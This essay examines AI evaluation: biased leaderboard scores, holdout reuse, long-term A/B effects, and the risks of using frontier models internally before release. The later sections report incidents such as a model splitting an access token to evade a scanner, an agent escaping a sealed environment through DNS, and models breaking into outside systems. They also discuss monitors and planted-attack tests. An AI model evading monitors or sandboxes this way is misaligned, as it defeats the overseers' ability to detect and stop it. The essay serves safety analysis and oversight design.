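The site's operators disputed the size of the effect that Singh and colleagues had simulated. The simulation paper is inconsistent, giving a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants in the main text but about 100 points from testing 10 in the summary of findings. The operators objected in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants' scores would vary. Their own analysis put the gain at around 11 points after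 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The accompanying note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, distinguishes real differences between variants, which a ranking should help developers find, from luck, which fades as new votes come in.

That distinction is right, but luck still affects the score a company announces at release. The identical copies' scores had margins of error of about 20 points either way, or a standard error of about 10. With that error, the top scorer among 27 equally good variants would look about 20 points better than it was, enough to pass several rivals. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would label the score provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived after release. Fresh votes remove the bias completely only if the final score excludes the votes used to choose the variant.

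A company choosing among its own checkpoints can follow the same principle by picking the best one with one set of questions and measuring its performance with another. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes splitting a test this way many times, which makes better use of a small number of questions.

### Tests that wear out

Reusing a test for every release also makes its scores less reliable, even if the company never trains on the questions. Engineers keep the changes that raised the score, including some that raised it by luck, and build on them. After many rounds, the model may be better suited to those questions than to the work they represent. A company that released a checkpoint every five hours would check its test scores about 1,750 times a year.

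Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how badly this can mislead, using pure noise. They generated 20,000 records, each with random values for 10,000 variables and a random label, so no method could predict the labels better than chance. Half the records were for training and half were a holdout, meaning data set aside for testing. Their simulated analyst kept only the variables that seemed linked to the label in the same way in both halves, then combined the 500 strongest. The resulting predictor appeared to be more than 63% accurate on the holdout, although its true accuracy was 50%.

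Their remedy, Thresholdout, puts an algorithm between the analyst and the holdout:

1. The analyst submits a model, and the algorithm scores it on both the training data and the holdout.
2. If the two scores are close (within about 4 points in the experiment), the algorithm returns the training score. The analyst learns only that it holds up.
3. If they are further apart, the algorithm returns the holdout score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
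4. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering and the analyst needs a new holdout.

Most answers reveal almost nothing about the holdout, so the same holdout can be used to check very many models as long as few of them overfit. On the random data, Thresholdout prevented the false result. The mathematics also works if the first score comes from something other than training data, so an AI company could let engineers see practice-test scores freely and use a hidden test only to confirm them.

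In practice, reusing tests has done less harm than the experiment might suggest. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites studies that collected new data for old image-recognition tests and found that models' scores changed but their ranking mostly held. An analysis of more than 100 data-science competitions also found little sign of severe overfitting. One explanation is that developers respond mainly to clear improvements on the best score so far and ignore small changes that may be luck. Another, from *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), is that models built for the same test often make very similar predictions, so their scores differ less by luck.

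Allouah and Duchi doubt that the first explanation applies to modern language models, because companies judge these on many criteria at once, such as coding, safety and cost. Each way of weighting the criteria can produce a different winner, so many more results can influence what developers do next. In the worst case, the number of test questions needed grows with the logarithm of the number of versions tested if there are only a few criteria, and with the square root of that number if there are enough. Going from 100 versions to 10,000 doubles the logarithm but multiplies the square root by ten.

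The researchers also deliberately attacked four language-model benchmarks. In 95% of trials, an attacker that could see results on separate tasks came first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones. This happened in 49% of trials when the attacker could see only new records in the overall score. These attacks took thousands of submissions, and nobody knows how often ordinary development has the same effect. A company can check its own tests by occasionally writing new questions of the same kind and seeing whether its latest models keep their lead.

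### Effects that take months

More users and questions reduce errors due to chance, but they can't reveal an effect that hasn't happened yet. Google had this problem with search advertising. Extra ads may bring in more money at first, but people who see too many poor ones gradually learn to ignore them. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured this learning.

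In an ordinary A/B test, the slow change in people's habits is hard to separate from the immediate effect of the ads, which is often much larger and varies with the season and other updates. Google therefore added a second stage, in which both groups saw the same ads after seeing different ones for up to several months. Any difference in their behavior during this stage had to come from what they had learned earlier.

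This design gives no results until the end, so Google also showed the new ads to a second group, chosen afresh each day from users who normally saw the old ones. On any given day, both groups saw the same ads, but only the long-term group had seen them long enough to adapt. Google could track how users adapted by comparing the groups each day. Users' willingness to click approached a new level along a roughly exponential curve.

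To see how this can mislead a short trial, suppose the effect on clicks after t days is

S − L(1 − e^(−t/τ))

where S is the immediate gain, L is the eventual loss from learning and τ sets the speed of learning. If S is 5%, L is 8% and τ is 30 days, clicks are up 3.3% after a week but down 2.6% after 90 days. A company that stopped after a week would launch the change. Running that week's trial with a hundred times as many users would only make it more confident in the wrong decision.

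Google's studies usually lasted about three months. Partly because of their results, Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business. They also learned to predict some long-term effects from ad quality, so they didn't have to wait three months to assess every change. But they needed a set of completed long studies to develop those predictions, and the effects of changes to page design remained much harder to predict.

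Chatbots probably have slow effects too. Over several months, people may come to trust a model too much or stop checking its work, and a brief A/B test like the one that favoured GPT-4o's flattering update would miss both changes. A company could use Google's method and compare long-term users of a new version with people who get it for only a day. But the company would have to leave the version unchanged for about three months, and Anthropic's recent Opus models have had successors after two.

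Alternatively, a company can measure the combined effect of many updates. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that Facebook runs thousands of A/B tests a day and keeps a holdout group of users who get none of the changes. An AI company could keep a small random group on one version of its model for six months while everyone else got each update. It wouldn't learn which update had caused a difference, but it could find out whether six months of updates had made people's work more accurate or left them more dependent on the model. The old version would still need security fixes, and the people using it would have to wait for any improvements.

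## Is use inside the company a safe first stage?

AI companies usually give a new model to their employees before their customers, even though staff miss many faults. They assume that few people will use it internally, and that they can watch this use closely and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. These assumptions suit a chatbot better than an agent. An agent inside an AI company may have access to source code, credentials and research systems, and may help build its successor before any outsider has tested the agent itself. In November 2026 OpenAI described the start of internal use as a major change in risk, and Anthropic promised to keep its newest models out of some research for two weeks.

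### Few users, wide access

If a trial version of Windows crashes, Microsoft loses some of its programmers' time. A faulty AI agent can do more damage, because it may have access to systems that no customer can reach. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI confines models most strictly during research, when it keeps them in sealed environments. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, models in internal deployment, where employees start using them for real work, can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure.

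The number of users is a poor measure of the risk. A hundred engineers who let an agent change the company's servers may put the company in more danger than a million people asking for recipes.

A company can monitor a model more easily during internal use because it controls the systems and can read the logs. OpenAI monitors all internal use in which a model can operate tools. But a capable model may learn what the safeguards detect. OpenAI reported in July that its long-running model, before the company paused it, had split an access token in two so that a scanner wouldn't recognise it.

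A company can also withdraw a model from staff more easily than from hundreds of millions of customers, but undoing the model's work is harder than withdrawing it. Code that the model wrote stays in use until someone replaces it, and the company can't recall data that the model has sent outside. If Anthropic found a serious fault in the model behind Claude Tag, the product engineers who rely on it for most of their code changes could have months of code to recheck. Research is the worst case, because a model that helped prepare its successor's training data could pass on a fault that remains after the model is withdrawn.

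### The warnings of 2025

METR argued in January 2025 that a model can be dangerous before its public release. Someone could steal its weights, an employee could misuse it, or the model itself could act against its developer's wishes. Tests timed to finish just before launch come too late for all of these, so METR wanted companies to test for dangerous abilities earlier.

Apollo Research made a longer case that April in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). Stix and colleagues expect AI companies to use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else can, and they describe two main dangers. A model that secretly pursued its own goals could use a role in AI research to shape its successors or gain resources. And even if its models had no faults, a company that used them for most of its research could pull far ahead of everyone else without the public or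 the government noticing. Stix and colleagues therefore want companies to extend their safety policies to internal use, decide in advance who may use a model and for what, and share some information with governments.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required adequate safeguards before deployment for any model with "High" capability, meaning enough to make existing routes to severe harm easier. Only models with "Critical" capability, which could open up entirely new routes to severe harm, also needed safeguards during development.

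The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, asked companies about internal use in a 2025 survey. OpenAI pointed to its rule for Critical models and said it had no such models. Of the other two companies, Zhipu AI and xAI, one had formal rules for internal use that were weaker than its release rules, and the other had no formal rules. The survey also asked whether outside safety tests came before or after broad internal deployment. One company answered that outside tests for scheming, hacking ability and situational awareness (what a model knows about its own circumstances) came first, while another said outside testing finished only after deployment. Three companies are too few to describe the industry, but their answers support METR's complaint about timing.

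In September 2026, less than 17 months after publishing the framework, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step, so a company can't treat its own network as a safe place to try out such a model.

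OpenAI's best reply to the critics is its experience with the long-running model, whose failures it found and dealt with before any customer could encounter them. This is a good reason to let staff use a model before customers do, but a weaker reason to give the model broad access on its first day, because OpenAI attributes that success to the limits.

### What companies now require first

OpenAI tightened its rules after its models broke into systems at Hugging Face in July 2026, as OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges. A model must now pass a safety review, which covers both the model and its safeguards, before it moves to the next stage:

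| Stage | Where the model works | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Sealed environments, with no internet connection while OpenAI trains its most advanced models | Three layers of isolation; monitoring of all output; an automatic stop if the model reaches the internet |
| Internal deployment | Employees' real work, with access to the internet, Slack, source code and infrastructure | Tests of alignment and of how easily people can monitor the model; filters against misuse; monitoring of all output |
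| External deployment | Products for individuals and organisations | More safety tests and automated attacks; outside tests of the most capable models; investigations after release |

Some tests before internal deployment look for particular failures, such as the model getting round a security restriction, and others replay past Codex sessions. OpenAI also gives staff the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that customers get. This makes staff testing more useful, because employees will run into some of the same wrongful refusals as customers. Staff who use Codex normally have to turn on Auto-Review, which checks risky actions and refers them back to the user. That protects the company only if the user reads the warning, and people who see many false alarms may stop reading them.

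In 日本時事新聞's summary, outside testing appears only at the third stage, so staff could be using a model for weeks before an independent tester sees it. But OpenAI does review the alerts from internal use before it decides on a release.

Sealed environments can fail too. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent training on search tasks used a badly configured DNS service, which translates internet names into addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the work two and a half hours later. It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers.

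OpenAI has a central switch, Control Room, that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. In the September case, most of the delay came after a person had started looking, and a faster switch wouldn't have shortened that. The company also needs rules for when the person on duty should stop a model before investigating.

Google DeepMind's requirement is narrower. Since September 2025, its Frontier Safety Framework has extended safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that reach its thresholds for advanced AI research. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptably low, like those engineers write for aircraft or nuclear plants. The thresholds let DeepMind avoid the extra work for less capable models, but the company has to recognise in time that a model has reached one.

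OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents even earlier, before they continue any reinforcement learning of a frontier model. OpenAI admits that it can't yet make these documents as rigorous as those in aviation.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would restrict one kind of internal use. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build even better ones.

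Under this wording, employees may start using the new model at once to write product code, answer questions, look for its faults, fix security problems or do safety research. They may also continue capability research with an older model. So the wait doesn't keep the new model away from the company's code and credentials.

It will sometimes be hard to tell permitted work from forbidden work. Amodei calls writing code to filter data a mundane use of AI, at the mild end of self-improvement, but better filtering gives the next model better training data. An engineer who uses the new model to speed up a shared software tool may be improving both a product and the next training run.

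Amodei recommends that the law require a longer wait, starting at 60 to 90 days, for models with significantly greater capabilities than their predecessors. A qualified agency could extend it substantially. Anthropic calls its own 14-day wait an experiment and may lengthen it. Two weeks is only half the testing time that the EU's code of practice considers appropriate, and a promise to wait doesn't commit Anthropic to finishing particular tests, although the company could use the time for them.

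Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes three other ways the company has slowed down. It put off the full internal deployment of one frontier model, which implies that some employees could use the model while others waited. It recently paused general releases of new frontier models. It also moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, which it will extend if its safety and security aren't good enough by then. Anthropic says no incident prompted that delay. The company moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

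Only the delayed internal deployment is directly relevant to dogfooding. The release pause protects customers, but if staff keep using models that customers can't get, people outside the company know less about what it has.

### Too short or too costly

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations of Claude would put AI beyond Anthropic's control, six 14-day waits would delay that by only 84 days, even if nobody made any progress during them. Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop, whatever its competitors do.

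Two estimates, both based on a model of AI progress by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, give somewhat different delays:

| Length of wait | Full automation of AI research | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | About 2 months later (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months later (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days later |

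The first two columns of estimates come from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and the last from Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. The delays can be longer than a single waiting period because each new model has to wait. They are still much shorter than one full waiting period per generation, because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly behind. The two sets of estimates aren't independent, and Lifland stresses that his are very uncertain.

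Lifland welcomes the idea of waiting periods and wants longer ones. He thinks the 14-day wait would also give companies practice, which may be its main value at first. But these forecasts estimate how much later powerful AI would arrive, not how many faults a company would find in a model during two weeks, which matters more for deciding whether staff should already be using it.

The main objection is that waiting reduces a company's lead. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026, Axios) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival, a six-week delay could use up half of its lead. The Next Web reported that earlier in 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, defended weaker safety commitments by arguing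 that it made little sense for the company to bind itself "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Lifland estimates that postponing the pretraining run by six weeks, while other research continues, would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he suspects the true delay is a little longer. If so, postponing the run gave little extra time for safety, but it also took little away from Anthropic's technical lead. It may still reduce sales, since customers compare the models they can buy. A 14-day wait would reduce them less, because the company could still sell the new model and use it for product work.

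Amodei supports a law requiring the longer wait, which would also bind his rivals, but he has adopted only the shorter one on his own. Häggström considers this a poor excuse when the danger is as great as Amodei believes.

### Should the public come first?

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026), who hosts a podcast on AI, proposes that no company should use a model to build its successor until the public has been using it for at least 90 days. This would reverse the usual order for the most sensitive work, though the company could still finish its safety tests before the release. Patel argues that if a company's monitors can't detect a user getting help with a biological weapon, the company can't trust them to detect a group of agents tampering with the next model's training data.

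The argument against treating internal use as safe is strong for faults in the model's own behaviour. A model that deceives people or ignores limits is at least as dangerous in a research system as in a customer's chat. OpenAI accepts this in part, since it doesn't let even its staff use a model that fails its alignment evaluation. The argument is weaker for misuse. A company might hold back an honest and obedient model because criminals would use it to break into hospitals. Vetted employees using the same model to repair software present a different risk, which explains why Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders.

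Patel also expects the gap between internal and public models to widen. Companies have to build filters, arrange cloud hosting and satisfy lawyers before a release, while internal research needs none of that. And as models improve faster, a gap of the same number of weeks means a larger difference in ability. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that if governments wait for the public release of a model capable of taking control, they will probably intervene too late. A long internal stage can therefore make each release safer but leave the public less prepared for what comes next. A company could reduce that conflict by publishing what its unreleased models can do and what staff use them for.

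Ninety days of public use would be hard to fit into the current pace of releases. Anthropic has recently replaced its Opus models sooner than that, so researchers would usually have to work with a model at least one generation old, which Patel would consider a benefit.

### What the law asks

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier-model developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework. The framework must explain how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round human oversight. It must also explain how they review their assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of their choosing, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of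 catastrophic risk from internal use.

The law doesn't set a waiting period, require an outside test or let the state forbid internal use. The word "extensively" is also open to interpretation. A company might reasonably decide that 50 engineers trying out a model isn't extensive use, even if those engineers run its training systems. The quarterly summaries are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders mostly see the published framework.

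New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, takes a similar approach. It requires AI developers to publish frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California normally allows 15 days.

European law focuses on models that companies put on the market. The preamble to the AI Act generally excludes purely internal use, unless that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice agree to assess severe risks throughout a model's life, including its development, but they don't have to provide the full safety report until the model goes on the market. OpenAI writes in its framework for meeting such rules that its risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", which leaves the timing largely up to the company.

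Amodei's proposed law would require much more. A company would have to assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and the government could block either step if the danger to the public were unacceptable. Lifland supports this but expects disputes over these decisions because the science of assessing risk is so immature. To use this power in time, the government would need to know about a model before its release, and today it depends largely on the company for that information.

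### Outside assessors on the inside

Embedded assessors, with nearly the same access as employees, could supply some of that knowledge. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei urged all leading developers to accept them, and Anthropic agreed to an assessment by METR in October. In November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as they would without help from AI. Nobody could have learned this by testing a released model. It also shows that AI already contributes a large part of Anthropic's progress, so the worry about models building their successors already applies there.

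OpenAI announced its own pilot on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that will assess the alignment of the company's models, its safeguards and its monitoring: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire (which studies the inner workings of models) and Transluce (which builds tools for examining AI systems). The protocols provide for a secure workplace on the premises, discussions with employees, a way to settle disputes, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, and they cover when assessors may publish their findings.

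Assessors with this access could examine a model as soon as staff begin to use it, weeks before an ordinary outside test. They could also read the alerts and talk to the engineers who dismissed them. But they depend on OpenAI for that access, and its leaders still decide whether internal use goes ahead. The first reports will be more convincing if they include what the assessors asked to see, when they saw it and whether OpenAI refused any request.

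### What would be good enough evidence

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three sources of evidence: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which people try to make the model misbehave. A company can finish the fixed tests and audits before staff get the model, but it can't monitor real use until they start using it. Some risk is therefore unavoidable, so it makes sense to start with work where a mistake would do little harm.

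For that work, a company could publish how many tasks staff gave the model and how many serious violations occurred, and estimate how many its safeguards missed. When OpenAI replayed past internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour about once in 1,600 tasks. If staff give a model 100,000 tasks a week and it attempts something serious at that rate, it will make about 63 attempts a week. If the safeguards stop 99% of them, one will get through roughly every 11 days. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the model can access, since an unwanted change to a test file is a nuisance but a stolen credential for the training system could be a disaster.

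A clean record can't establish the 99%, because a model that hides its misbehaviour also produces a clean record. The company, or preferably an embedded assessor, can measure the catch rate by planting misbehaviour. Engineers would write realistic attacks, or have another model carry them out under supervision, and insert them into internal sessions without telling the people who watch the alerts. If the safeguards caught all of 300 planted attacks, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 1% of attacks of that kind. Showing that they miss fewer than one in a thousand would require catching all of about 3,000. The assessor should also time each response from the first forbidden action to the final stop, because an agent can copy a password before a person can open the alert.

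The company could also check whether earlier outside testing is worth the delay. Each time staff discover a serious fault, it could give the first checkpoint staff used to outside evaluators who don't know about the fault, and see whether the evaluators find it within two or four weeks. If they usually do, the company should wait for outside tests before giving the model access to code and credentials. If they rarely do, waiting protects the company less than tighter permissions would, and a trial with a few closely watched employees could reasonably start sooner.
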